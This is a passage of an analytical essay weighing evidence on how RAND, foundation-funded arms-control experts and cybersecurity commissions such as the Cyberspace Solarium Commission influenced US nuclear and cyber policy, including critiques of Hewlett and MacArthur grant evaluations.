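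McNamara soon dropped the promise to spare cities because the European allies objected, and one purpose of the Athens speech had been to discourage them from building their own nuclear forces. The options and reserves were a more substantial result, but Szalai does not follow the war plans far enough to show whether commanders could have fought a war that spared cities.

The Air Force had taken up counterforce partly to defend its bomber program. McNamara adopted the strategy but cut bomber purchases to zero in the fiscal 1963 budget and spent more on missiles, including the Navy's Polaris.

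### Locks on nuclear weapons

The claim that RAND's work on accidents and unauthorised use changed policy rests mainly on the account of Fred Ikle, the former RAND analyst who wrote the study. In *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, written decades later, he recalls recommending that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that weapons have coded locks. He writes that RAND sent him to brief the Pentagon, where LeMay heard of the study and "commanded a blizzard of actions to implement every one of the recommendations".

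RAND issued Ikle's memorandum, "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation", on 15 October 1958. It proposed locks, and sensors that would stop a warhead from firing unless it had been through the conditions of a real launch or drop. In a catalogue entry on the document, Wellerstein (2018) describes it as a key text in the history of nuclear safety and says it was part of a wider discussion at the time.

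The rival explanation is that engineers were already working on the problem. The National Security Archive (2022) has released a history by William Stevens, a former official at Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the American arsenal. In February 1959, four months after Ikle's memorandum, Sandia and the two laboratories that designed the warheads produced what Stevens called the first "manifesto" on nuclear safety, but their work on it seems to have begun in 1957. In October 1961, a second Sandia report recommended a two-person rule and coded controls.

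The second report casts doubt on Ikle's account, because Sandia should not have needed to repeat two of the recommendations three years later if LeMay had carried them all out soon after the briefing. LeMay's authority covered only the Air Force, though, and Sandia was writing about weapons held by all the services, so he could well have ordered two-person control for his own units. But Sandia's engineers developed the locks, which became known as permissive action links, in the early 1960s for weapons stationed overseas, where the worry was that somebody might seize or misuse them. Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, likewise traces most control systems to political concerns, such as the basing of weapons in potentially unstable countries.

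Air Force officers may not have welcomed such devices. When Sandia's engineers described the new sensors as "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. Accidents may have changed more minds than any memorandum did. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One went through most of its arming sequence, and a switch in the "safe" position prevented it from exploding.

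There is about an even chance that Ikle's work hastened the Air Force's adoption of two-person control. Finding an order from LeMay that cited the memorandum and was dated soon after the briefing would make that much more likely. RAND may have added to the case for locks, but it probably did not cause the government to adopt them, since the laboratories that could build them were already thinking about the same danger.

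### Influence on a sponsor

If Kuklick is right, the Air Force would have taken RAND's advice only when it served the service's interests. The turboprop bomber, the fate of ground refuelling and the sudden appeal of counterforce all fit that pattern. The basing study fits less well, because Strategic Air Command accepted its finding that a surprise attack could destroy the force on the ground, which nobody there wanted to hear. Kuklick's thesis can explain this if one adds that the Air Force accepted the problem but chose its own solution. The thesis is harder to reconcile with McNamara, who used a strategy the Air Force had promoted for its own purposes while cutting the Air Force's bombers.

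Popular histories can explain why the strategists became famous, but not why the government carried out so few of their recommendations. Kaplan himself reports that Air Force officers hated the bombing study and that little of the basing study made it into the war plans.

Szalai's account fits the record best, but it is also the hardest to prove wrong. He separates influence on beliefs from influence on decisions, which is reasonable, since the basing study clearly changed what people talked about. But he can explain any study's success or failure by how well it suited its setting, and when officials ignore the recommendations he can still find influence on beliefs. His evidence about those beliefs is mixed. He writes that the Air Force quickly absorbed the distinction between a first and a second strike, but also that when Strategic Air Command argued with the other services over targets,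 it kept counting the targets it could destroy rather than the bombers that would survive an attack.

The Air Force, as RAND's sponsor, also shaped the evidence of RAND's influence. RAND left the short basing report out of its index of publications and held back the full version so that the Air Force could prepare for criticism. In the full version, the analysts changed "programmed system" to "formerly programmed system" to show that the Air Force was already acting. Wohlstetter explained that an adviser who wants a policy changed often has to avoid taking credit, and that it is even better if the decision maker thinks the idea was his own. Someone who compared only the published report with Air Force policy could therefore conclude that RAND was describing changes the Air Force had made by itself.

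Advisers can also adjust their advice to suit a sponsor before they deliver it. Wohlstetter and his colleagues printed the usual notice that their views were not the official views of the Air Force, and their conclusions were certainly unwelcome. But they avoided recommending a bomber and left the choice of targets alone after seeing what happened to Paxson. Another analyst, Ed Barlow, recalled that RAND would disagree with an Air Force position and explain why, but would avoid sounding critical. RAND also had to rely on the Air Force's estimates of Soviet forces after the CIA stopped sending its own to contractors in 1958, and the Air Force's were consistently higher. That may be one reason why RAND was wrong about the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

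Agreement between RAND's advice and Air Force decisions proves little by itself. The best evidence that RAND influenced the Air Force, its sponsor, is that the Air Force accepted an unwelcome finding that its bombers were vulnerable. RAND began looking for other clients in the late 1950s, after the Air Force had repeatedly tried to control its research. Its clearest effect on how the government talked about nuclear war came soon afterwards, through Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who had hired several RAND analysts and had no institutional interest in defending the bomber force.

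## Arms control experts and the foundations that funded them

RAND depended on the Air Force, but many of the experts who tried to limit nuclear weapons lived on grants from private foundations. Foundations had no weapons programs to defend and could not order anyone to adopt a study, so these experts had to persuade officials who had not paid for their advice. Two foundations have published evaluations of their nuclear grants, which show how hard it is to find out what the grants achieved. Earlier, two political scientists had argued from the historical record that arms control experts changed what the superpowers did.

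### Experts and the superpowers

In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, Emanuel Adler argued that a small group of American strategists and scientists made the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 possible. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles to a few sites. By the early 1960s the group, centred on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had reasoned that if neither side could block the other's retaliation, neither would gain by striking first or have to build more missiles to get through the other's defences.

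Adler's evidence is the order of events and the people involved. The group published its ideas before either government proposed limiting missile defences. Some members joined the Kennedy administration, and others explained the theory to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs. In June 1967 Robert McNamara put the argument to the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, who rejected it because he thought defences saved lives, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

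Sceptics reply that Soviet leaders had reasons to sign that did not depend on the theory. The United States was building a system they probably could not match, and both governments wanted to save money. President Nixon had reason to trade the system away, since the Senate had come within one vote of stopping it in 1969. The Soviet Union also kept adding offensive missiles after 1972, which fits a bargain struck for advantage at least as well as a change of belief. Adler's case is therefore stronger for the form of the American proposal than for Soviet acceptance of it. Records of Soviet officials using the theory in internal debates would help his case considerably.

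Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that Soviet scientists in regular contact with Americans helped bring about Soviet restraint on nuclear tests and missile defence. In 1986, for example, American scientists set up seismic monitors near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, under an agreement between the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group. Mikhail Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests the year before, and the project showed that foreigners could check such a halt. In Evangelista's account, this kind of influence was uneven because the Soviet state gave outsiders few ways to reach decision-makers, but a scientist who reached the leader could change policy quickly.

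The main objection to crediting the scientists is that Gorbachev chose which ones to listen to. A weak economy also gave him reason to cut the cost of the arms race whatever they told him, and Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth have argued that economic decline largely explains the Soviet retreat from the Cold War. Decline is a good explanation for some kind of retreat, but it does not explain why the Soviets allowed American instruments beside a test site. Here too, the case that the scientists influenced the form of the policy is stronger than the case that they influenced the decision to change course.

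### The Nunn-Lugar Act

Foundations most often cite the Nunn-Lugar Act as their success in this field. Congress passed it in late 1991, allowing the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its budget to help the Soviet Union secure and destroy nuclear and other weapons. Its sponsors were Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican.

Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. According to one published by the Commonwealth Club, a public affairs forum in California, a Harvard-Stanford team conceived the approach in 1990 and 1991 with money mainly from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes from a conversation with Carl Robichaud, a Carnegie grant-maker, credit research funded by the MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford foundations. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) says its grants for meetings of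 experts laid the groundwork for the law.

The most careful account is the historian Benjamin Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), which compares the recollections of the people involved with foundation reports and academic studies. After hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, Nunn met him in Moscow and came home convinced that Washington had to help keep Soviet weapons under central control. Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to send humanitarian aid. He and Nunn combined their plans in the annual defence bill, but the White House gave little support, opponents saw the plan as aid to the Soviet Union, and the two men withdrew it.

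Meanwhile Ashton Carter of Harvard and his colleagues had written *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a study of what might happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal if the country broke up. Carnegie and MacArthur grants had funded the task force that produced it. David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, arranged for Carter to brief Nunn and Lugar. On 21 November Carter spoke to a larger group of senators at a breakfast, using an analysis that a colleague had flown down the night before, as he recalled in remarks published by the U.S. Department of Defense. Carter then worked with the two senators' staff on a bill, which Congress soon passed.

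Nunn later said that the report "had an astounding effect", in remarks archived by the Clinton White House. This is good evidence because Nunn had tried and failed without the report, so he could compare. His dates are less reliable. He put the withdrawal of the first plan in late September and the report in early November, but Soskis found that only a few weeks separated the failure from the new law.

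Several of Soskis's sources treat the failed plan as a kind of scientific control, since Congress rejected a similar idea before the briefings and accepted it afterwards. But by then Nunn had also gained a Republican partner, the Soviet Union was closer to collapse, and four Soviet analysts had come to Washington to ask for help storing and dismantling weapons. Sara Zahra Kutchesfahani, whose 2010 dissertation Soskis summarises, thought the Soviet visitors did more than anyone to convey a sense of crisis. In her account, the senators then used the experts' research to make the case to Congress.

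The Soviet collapse would probably have led Congress to act eventually. Nunn was already worried about the weapons, had his own expert staff, and chaired the relevant committee. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the report, but almost certainly not as fast. The report very probably contributed to the law's passing in 1991. Its effect on the law's content is less clear, because Soskis had not compared the report with the bill.

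A foundation's claim needs one more step than the scholars' claim, because the scholars might have written the report without the grant. If the grant worked only through the report, its effect is the product of two gains:

effect of the grant = (gain in the chance of the report) × (gain in the chance of the law)

In an invented example, the grant raised the chance of a timely report from 40 to 90 per cent, and the report raised the chance of a law that year from 20 to 70 per cent. The grant therefore raised the chance of a law by 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points, half the effect of the report. Carnegie could add to that estimate to account for Hamburg's introductions, which were a second way to reach the senators.

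By 2009 the programme had helped to dismantle or eliminate 7,514 warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles and 32 nuclear submarines. Carnegie and Harvard can't claim credit for all of these, because the START treaty, signed in July 1991, already required deep cuts in missiles and bombers, and Congress might have funded the work later. They can more reasonably claim that the work began months sooner, and those months may have been the most dangerous. The scholars also helped carry out the programme from inside government. Carter ran it as an assistant secretary of defense under President Clinton, and William Perry of Stanford became secretary of defense.

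### Hewlett and the New START campaign

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which later funded cybersecurity policy, began funding nuclear security work in 2008. As the programme closed, the foundation hired the consulting firm ORS Impact to evaluate it. In *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, ORS Impact (2015) counted 128 grants worth $24.7 million over seven years. More than half the money went to five organisations, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Ploughshares Fund and Stanford University.

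ORS Impact read 720 reports by grantees and programme officers and interviewed 35 people: 15 grantees, seven advisers or Hewlett staff, four people who worked for other funders, and nine other experts and leaders in the field. It asked where Hewlett had made a difference and where there had been meaningful progress, and deliberately did not judge the programme by whether it had won policy changes. ORS Impact argued that policy can take decades to change and that outside events, such as the Fukushima disaster, can matter as much as good work by grantees.

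The Hewlett Foundation set more than 100 policy targets for its arms control programme. It kept ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty as a target after some interviewees thought the chance had gone. Programme officers judged that over 80 per cent of grants had met their targets, but ORS Impact doubted that grantees' reports were candid, since grantees could lose future funding by admitting failure.

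The evaluation nevertheless counted policy wins, most prominently New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Interviewees said that Hewlett had helped turn a scattered field into a coordinated campaign centred on Ploughshares, and that this was a key factor in the treaty's adoption. ORS Impact added that Hewlett was probably not the only cause. Another win, a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors, was not a government decision. With over 100 targets, some were likely to be met whatever Hewlett did, so counting the wins and setting aside the losses will make almost any large programme look effective.

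The campaign claimed influence over New START, but there are other strong explanations for the treaty's approval. President Obama wanted the treaty, military leaders supported it, and he promised large sums for the nuclear arsenal to win Republican votes. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed, so the campaign would have had to account for seven votes to decide the result. The campaign could also have mattered by helping to get the vote held before newly elected Republicans took their seats in January. The evaluators did not list senators or their staff among the groups they interviewed, although those people could best have explained the votes.

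The treaty expired in February 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control* reported. Its expiry limits the period for which anyone can claim its benefits, but doesn't change who influenced the 2010 vote.

### MacArthur's larger bet

In 2015, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation set the much more ambitious goal of ending world production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons, and eliminating existing stocks. The programme was one of its Big Bets, which were large, time-limited programmes. MacArthur expected the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, agreements and habits that restrain nuclear weapons, to be stable by 2025, and a global agreement on the materials to be possible by 2030.

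ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) covers 228 grants totalling $100.8 million to 88 organisations. Its evidence was much broader than the Hewlett evaluation's. ORS Impact conducted 146 interviews, surveyed grantees, read their publications, and tracked what members of Congress posted about nuclear issues and how they acted on nuclear bills.

The interviews leaned towards people with a stake in the answer. According to an annex published by the MacArthur Foundation, 87 were with grantees and 14 with congressional fellows funded by MacArthur. The evaluators reached 21 of the 40 officials they identified, and grantees had suggested most of those. Grantees might overstate their influence to keep their funding, a risk acknowledged in the annex. Foundation staff also reviewed the questions and the lists of interviewees.

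A bigger data set does not settle whether experts influenced government decisions, as the congressional data show. In the Senate of 2019 and 2020, members who had hosted a MacArthur-funded fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills. The fellows may have prompted the bills, or senators already interested in nuclear weapons may have been the ones who asked for a fellow. ORS Impact said it could not tell how far the fellows had influenced their hosts.

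ORS Impact linked grantees to four actions in particular countries. Each has an obvious rival explanation.

| Action | What happened | Evidence of grantees' influence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina | Congress allowed the energy secretary to stop construction in 2017, and the plant closed in 2018 | Years of critical studies, which officials said shaped the debate | The projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion |
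| Safer fuel for US naval submarines | Congress funded research from 2016, at $5 million a year and later $10 million | Congressional staff confirmed it, and naval officials had resisted | Some members may already have wanted the research |
| Japan's plutonium stockpile | A 2018 white paper accepted the need to reduce it, and a later statement used some of a grantee's recommendations | Former US officials confirmed it | Most of the reactors meant to use the plutonium had been shut since 2011 |
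| Nuclear waste in Finland | A grantee and the regulator piloted a blockchain record of buried fuel | They worked on it together | Finland was already developing underground storage |

The claim about submarine fuel research is the strongest. The Navy did not want to change its fuel, few other groups were likely to press for it, and people inside Congress confirmed the grantees' role. But the sums were small, and funding research falls well short of converting a fleet. The claim about the plutonium plant is weaker because the plant's cost alone might have ended the project. Congress later funded the production of plutonium cores for bombs at the same site. The evaluators interviewed no officials from non-Western governments, so nobody who made the decision in Japan confirmed that claim. The Finnish project is a useful collaboration, but it is a pilot rather than a change of policy.

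ORS Impact looked for a "line of sight" to the main goal, meaning that progress so far made the later steps likely. It found no clear one to either the 2025 or the 2030 goal. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal and two arms control treaties. World stocks of highly enriched uranium fell from about 1,370 tonnes in 2015 to 1,315 in 2019, but the margin of error on each figure is at least 125 tonnes. The evaluators found no link between that change and the grants. They also questioned whether research and dialogue alone could ever produce a global agreement.

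### Three grades of gain

ORS Impact described progress under worsening conditions using a scheme from Liz Ruedy of the Democracy Fund, an American foundation. A palliative gain slows a decline, a stabilising gain prevents further decline, and a transformative gain improves the situation. Unofficial talks between former American and Russian officials were palliative, for example, because they kept people talking while formal relations broke down. One grantee said the work on the Iran deal made its death slow rather than quick.

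The grades are useful because they can count a grant as a success even when conditions are getting worse. Suppose a treaty has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next five years when a grant begins. Two years later the chance is 30 per cent, but without the grant it would have been 20. The grant raised the chance by 10 percentage points, although comparing the start with the end would show a drop of 20.

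A palliative gain is visible only against an estimate of how bad things would otherwise have been, so a funder can always claim that a failed programme slowed the decline. The grades also describe the direction of events, not the strength of the evidence that grantees affected them. They are more useful as predictions. MacArthur's plan had marked its work with Congress as potentially transformative, but the evaluators judged the legislative results to be mostly palliative or stabilising. The shortfall is clear because MacArthur had stated its expectation beforehand.

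Claims that grantees stopped a policy change need the same caution. ORS Impact credited grantees with helping senators to block new sanctions on Iran. Most proposed changes to American policy fail anyway, so their defeat is weak evidence of the grantees' influence unless the sanctions were likely to pass.

### The closing grants

MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field after a review in late 2020 and spent about $30 million on final grants from 2021. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, wrote that these grants would focus less on policy outcomes and more on the field itself. The money went to bringing in new people, challenging deterrence theory, studying the security risks of expanding nuclear power, and supporting established organisations.

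The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. The evaluators rated progress in each area as none, some, mixed or good. They gave a "good" rating only to support for established organisations. Nearly half of those organisations had found some replacement funding, but most still worried about how they would carry on. The evaluators rated progress on deterrence and nuclear power as "some" and progress on bringing in new people as "mixed".

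These grades are not comparable with the 2020 findings, because keeping an organisation open is a much easier goal than ending plutonium production and is not evidence of any effect on government policy. They are more useful to funders who want to know whether the field survived. A few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

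### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur said it was winding down its nuclear security funding because of the evaluation's main finding. Valerie Chang, quoted in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, said the data showed no clear path to the goal. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page repeats this finding but also credits grantees with a "significant impact" on nuclear risk.

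Grantees found the reason hard to accept. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it puzzling that the board had not simply chosen a different nuclear goal. The association had a strong interest in the answer, since it was then receiving $400,000 a year from MacArthur, about a quarter of its budget. Its point is still good, because the evaluation explains why MacArthur would end this particular bet but not why it would leave the field. MacArthur itself warned that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would be a "misuse", and described the report as one of several inputs to the board's review.

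Other people in the field pointed to changes inside the foundation. A new president arrived in 2019, and the director of the nuclear programme left the following year, so the programme lost its main advocate. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* shows that other programmes were closing too. However, MacArthur ended the nuclear programme earlier than planned, soon after the evaluators reported.

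The evaluation probably influenced the timing of the exit, but the foundation's priorities probably had more to do with the decision to leave altogether. Board papers from before September 2020 could settle much of this. If they show that directors were already discussing an exit, the evaluation would have mainly justified a choice already made.

Michael Krepon, a founder of the Stimson Center, which MacArthur also funded, rejected the test itself. His *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* argued that success in this field is partly what does not happen, and that every year without nuclear war was a success for the funders. A count of new treaties does miss prevention, but the absence of war is weak evidence that grants prevented it. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war would have been 1 per cent without the foundations and half that with them. The chance of 40 years without nuclear war would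 be about 67 per cent without the foundations and 82 per cent with them. Seeing 40 such years would then multiply the odds that the grants had worked by only 1.2. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any small annual risk.

John Tierney directed the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another group that lost its MacArthur funding. He cited a measure that outsiders can check, the fall in the number of nuclear weapons from over 70,000 to under 15,000 since the Reagan administration. But the end of the Cold War is an obvious alternative explanation, and nobody has shown how much smaller the drop would have been without the experts.

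### Judging grants when politics turns

MacArthur chose its goal while President Obama was holding summits on nuclear security, a year before Donald Trump won the 2016 election. ORS Impact, which evaluated the work, could not tell how much of the disappointing result came from the change of president and how much from flaws in the plan, because it could not observe what would have happened under a different president. It listed a difficult environment, limited data and gaps in the theory of change as possible explanations.

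They could still compare parts of the programme. Congress funded the submarine research and allowed the plutonium plant to close under Trump, so a hostile climate did not block everything. Both decisions were narrow and technical, and neither needed another country to agree. The work that depended on the president or on Russia did much worse. The climate therefore seems to have mattered a great deal for treaties, and moving money towards narrower goals might have achieved more.

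An evaluation can also judge how the funder responded. In 2017 MacArthur's board put more money into protecting the nuclear regime but did not significantly change its methods or expected outcomes. The foundation controlled that decision, so the evaluators could fairly criticise it regardless of who was US president.

Funders could judge their grantees' influence more easily by recording two forecasts when they make a grant, one assuming a friendly government and the other a hostile one. In an invented example, a foundation gives a treaty a 60 per cent chance under a friendly president and 5 per cent under a hostile one. Failure under the hostile president would then be very weak evidence about the grantees, and success under the friendly one would not be much stronger. Hewlett's grantees got New START under a president who wanted it, while MacArthur's worked under one who was withdrawing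 from treaties. If the political climate is a reason not to blame MacArthur's grantees for the treaties that collapsed, it is also a reason to give Hewlett's less credit for New START.

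## Cybersecurity policy since 2008

In December 2008, a few weeks before Barack Obama became president, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency*. The commission that wrote it had been meeting for about a year, and its co-chairs included Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Republican. In February 2009 Obama ordered a 60-day review of federal cybersecurity. In May he released the result, the Cyberspace Policy Review, and promised to appoint a White House official to coordinate cybersecurity policy.

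Several of the administration's positions resemble the commission's proposals, but most of the matches have an earlier source.

| CSIS proposal, December 2008 | Administration's position | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| A senior White House adviser on cyberspace | Adopted in a weaker form | Obama promised a national cyber adviser in July 2008 |
| A declaration that cyberspace is a vital national asset | Adopted | Obama promised this in the same speech |
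| Build on President Bush's cybersecurity programme | Adopted | Melissa Hathaway, who led the review, had helped run that programme |
| Stronger proof of identity online | The review called for a national strategy, published in 2011 | The government had set identity standards for its own staff since 2004 |
| A new National Office for Cyberspace | Not adopted | |
| Regulation of security in critical industries | Rejected, as Obama ruled out dictating standards to companies | |

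Obama made his two promises at Purdue University five months before the CSIS report came out. The commission was already at work, so its members may have given his campaign the ideas, and a dated memo from one of them would considerably strengthen CSIS's claim of influence. The review team also received more than 100 papers, so other groups could claim credit for the same passages.

The commission's recommendations failed when the new administration was not already inclined to follow them. Its report probably did not affect whether Obama appointed a cyber adviser. There is about an even chance that the report contributed to the identity strategy, for which the earlier source is weaker.

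### The National Cyber Director

In January 2021, Congress created an office much like the one Obama had declined to set up. The proposal came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had established in the fiscal 2019 defence law to recommend a strategy against major cyberattacks. Four of its fourteen members were sitting legislators: Senators Angus King and Ben Sasse, and Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin. Its executive director, Mark Montgomery, had been policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-458*. That committee writes the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

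The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020, including a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director. On 25 June, Langevin and Gallagher introduced a bill to create the post, and the House added it to that year's defence bill. Nextgov's *Solarium commissioners focus on cyber director, better attribution* (2020) reported that the House bill included at least 22 of the commission's more than 50 legislative proposals by July. FCW (2020) reported that the commission was doing less well in the Senate. In a statement from Senator Angus King's office, the co-chairs later thanked Senator Mike Rounds for getting the director into the final text. President Trump vetoed the defence bill, mainly over unrelated matters, and the Senate completed the override on 1 January 2021 by 81 votes to 13.

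The recommendation almost certainly led to the law, because the same people wrote both. It is harder to tell whether the law would have passed without the commission. Langevin told the House that the provision was the result of "more than 10 years of deliberative thought and advocacy" (Congressional Record, 2020). In testimony that July, he said the idea was not new and that he had worked on it with the CSIS commission in 2008.

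The main rival explanation is that John Bolton, as national security adviser, abolished the White House post of cybersecurity coordinator in 2018. A House hearing record published by the National Security Archive describes widespread bipartisan concern about the move, and SC Magazine reported that the Government Accountability Office called such a post "urgently needed". But a bill that Langevin co-sponsored soon after the abolition, to put a cyber office in the White House, did not pass. The same idea became law within ten months of the Solarium report, so the commission very probably helped it pass when it did.

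Some White House cyber post would probably have returned in 2021 even without the commission. Lawfare notes that President Biden separately created a deputy national security adviser for cybersecurity, which he could do without Congress. The commission's clearest effect was to have the post set up by law. A president can abolish a staff job alone, as Bolton's decision showed, but needs Congress to abolish an office created by law. CSIS also deserves a small part of the credit, because Langevin took the idea from its commission to the later one.

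The director's powers have been a weakness from the start. In 2020 Philip Reitinger, a former homeland security official, objected that the post would have no explicit authority over offensive military operations and would conflict with the commission's plan to strengthen the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to FCW. Ma (2025) wrote in the commission's own progress review, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, that the office could examine agencies' cyber budgets but had no authority to align them.

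### The Solarium scorecard

The commission's annual progress reviews grade each of the 82 recommendations.

| Grade (share of 82) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 22% | 30.5% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.4% |
| Nearing implementation | 13.4% | 28% | 28% | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| On track | 43.9% | 26.8% | 22% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Progress limited | 15.9% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 11% |
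| Significant barriers | 4.9% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

"Implemented" means that Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order, or the government has taken some other definitive action. The grade doesn't cover what officials did to carry out the decision. "Nearing implementation" includes recommendations that are partly in law, and "on track" requires only a sign that somebody is considering the idea. In 2025, the top three grades together covered 87 per cent of recommendations, but only 35 per cent were "implemented".

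The 2021 defence law required the commission to review progress on its own recommendations every year. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a non-profit project, CSC 2.0, with most of its money from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. Montgomery stayed on as executive director. Ma explains the status of each recommendation in a few sentences with references, so outsiders can check the grades more easily than those of most organisations that score themselves.

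Ma writes that more than three-quarters of the commission's 116 recommendations, a total that includes later papers, are implemented or nearly so, but her chart shows 79 of 116, or 68 per cent. The reported rate also depends on the total used. In 2023 the commission could report 40.2 per cent of the original 82 or 36.2 per cent of all 116, and Edwards (2023), in *CSC 2.0 Report*, used the lower figure.

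The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's counts of its legislative success also vary. In January 2021 the commission announced that the defence law drew on 25 of its recommendations (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2021). In August, its scorecard rated only 18 of 82 recommendations (22 per cent) as implemented. Both counts can be right, because a clause may enact only part of a recommendation and some of the 25 may come from later papers. But a funder who saw only the January figure would have overestimated the commission's success.

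The number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 to 29 in 2025. Ma blames cuts to budgets, staff and cyber diplomacy, and the lack of stable leadership at several agencies. Some of the fall came from the government reversing earlier decisions. For example, the Biden administration had re-established a centre for combining intelligence on cyber threats, but the director of national intelligence announced its closure in August 2025.

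Other losses came from poor implementation. The State Department's cyber bureau is still established in law, so under the published definition it should still count as implemented. Ma downgraded it because funding and staff cuts threatened its work and it had no ambassador. That is sensible, but she did not apply the same standard everywhere. She describes the recommendation for a cyber incident reporting law as fully implemented because Congress passed one in 2022, although CISA had not finished the rules companies would have to follow. Part of the fall may therefore reflect stricter grading.

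Neither the rise nor the fall measures the commission's influence. If the commission caused Congress to create the State Department's bureau, a later administration's cuts to the bureau's staff do not change that. The rise includes proposals that Congress had taken up before the commission reported. The House had passed a bill for a cyber office at the State Department in January 2018. Senators Ron Johnson and Maggie Hassan had introduced a bill in December 2019 to let CISA issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems. The commission recommended both measures in March 2020, and its reviewers later counted both as implemented. The commission may still have helped them pass.

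According to MSSP Alert, the 2021 defence law had 77 cyber provisions, 50 of which came from congressional committees rather than the commission. Commissioners Sasse and Langevin also worked on many of those 50, so it is hard to separate the commission's influence from ordinary legislative work.

The Solarium record is a poor benchmark for an outside think tank because the commission had a mandate from Congress, members who could introduce its bills, and a director who knew the committee staff. Even so, nine months after its report, only about a third of its recommendations were in law in any form. An outside group that reports a similar rate should explain how it managed without those advantages. Zoë Baird proposed a similar commission for AI in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), and its scorecard should be read with the same caution.

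Having four legislators on the commission helped most when a proposal did not require their colleagues to give anything up. The commission also asked Congress to put cybersecurity under one committee in each chamber, which would have taken power from existing committees. Ma reports that Congress has shown "no appetite" for this change.

### Hewlett's bet on a field

From 2014 to 2023, many cyber policy experts relied on the Hewlett Foundation for funding. Its Cyber Initiative spent $163.6 million over that period, with $157 million going to 344 grants and the rest to 74 contracts. The initiative aimed to build a field of people who understood both technology and policy, not to influence particular government decisions.

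For the Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016), consultants interviewed more than 30 people two years into the work. They found that most officials got outside expertise by calling people they already trusted. "I pick up the phone, always," one former policymaker said. Another said he worked 20-hour days, had time for a few internal papers at most, and had turned to about 20 experts he knew for advice. Every former policymaker they interviewed doubted the usefulness of most academic cyber research.

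That last finding is weaker than it sounds. The consultants interviewed six people from government policymaking and two from the military or intelligence agencies, and counted some people in more than one group, so "every former policymaker" refers to only a handful. Hewlett's programme officer also helped draw up an early list of interviewees, and about half of those interviewed were grantees. However, the complaint is more credible because several academics and think tank staff also made it about their own side's work, against their own interests.

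Advice by telephone leaves no citations, and it favours people with government experience because officials trust them. The evaluation found that officials asked a small group of well-known experts about everything, including subjects the experts knew little about.

Access did not guarantee influence. One grantee said that officials would happily send a junior staff member to meet outside experts, listen politely and change nothing. Another said that influence takes public pressure first, then access to the right people, and only then something to propose.

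The evaluation named several reports as successful, including the CSIS commission's, and credited their success to a varied group of authors and good timing. This is evidence that the CSIS report had a good reputation eight years later, but the evaluation doesn't identify any decision it changed. "Don't Panic", a Harvard report on encryption, did well by the same standard, with press coverage and testimony in Congress. Yet several prominent interviewees had never heard of it, including former policymakers still active in the field. "Don't Panic" cost Hewlett between $380,000 and $500,000, depending on which of the evaluation's figures is used, while three universities received $15 million each. The cost comparison is suggestive, but a university programme that trains students cannot show results as quickly as a report can.

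The final evaluation, Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), found that the field had become stronger and better connected. Enrolment in cyber programmes at the funded universities had risen, new think tank programmes had opened, and more journalists could report on the subject accurately. Informing Change wrote that the grantees' contribution to policy was "difficult to fully capture" because much of the exchange was informal or confidential.

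That explanation is fair but incomplete. The evaluators drew on documents, earlier surveys, and interviews with foundation staff, consultants, other funders and a sample of grantees. They did not list officials who had received the advice, although those officials could have described confidential conversations without naming anyone. The 2016 study had included interviews with some such officials.

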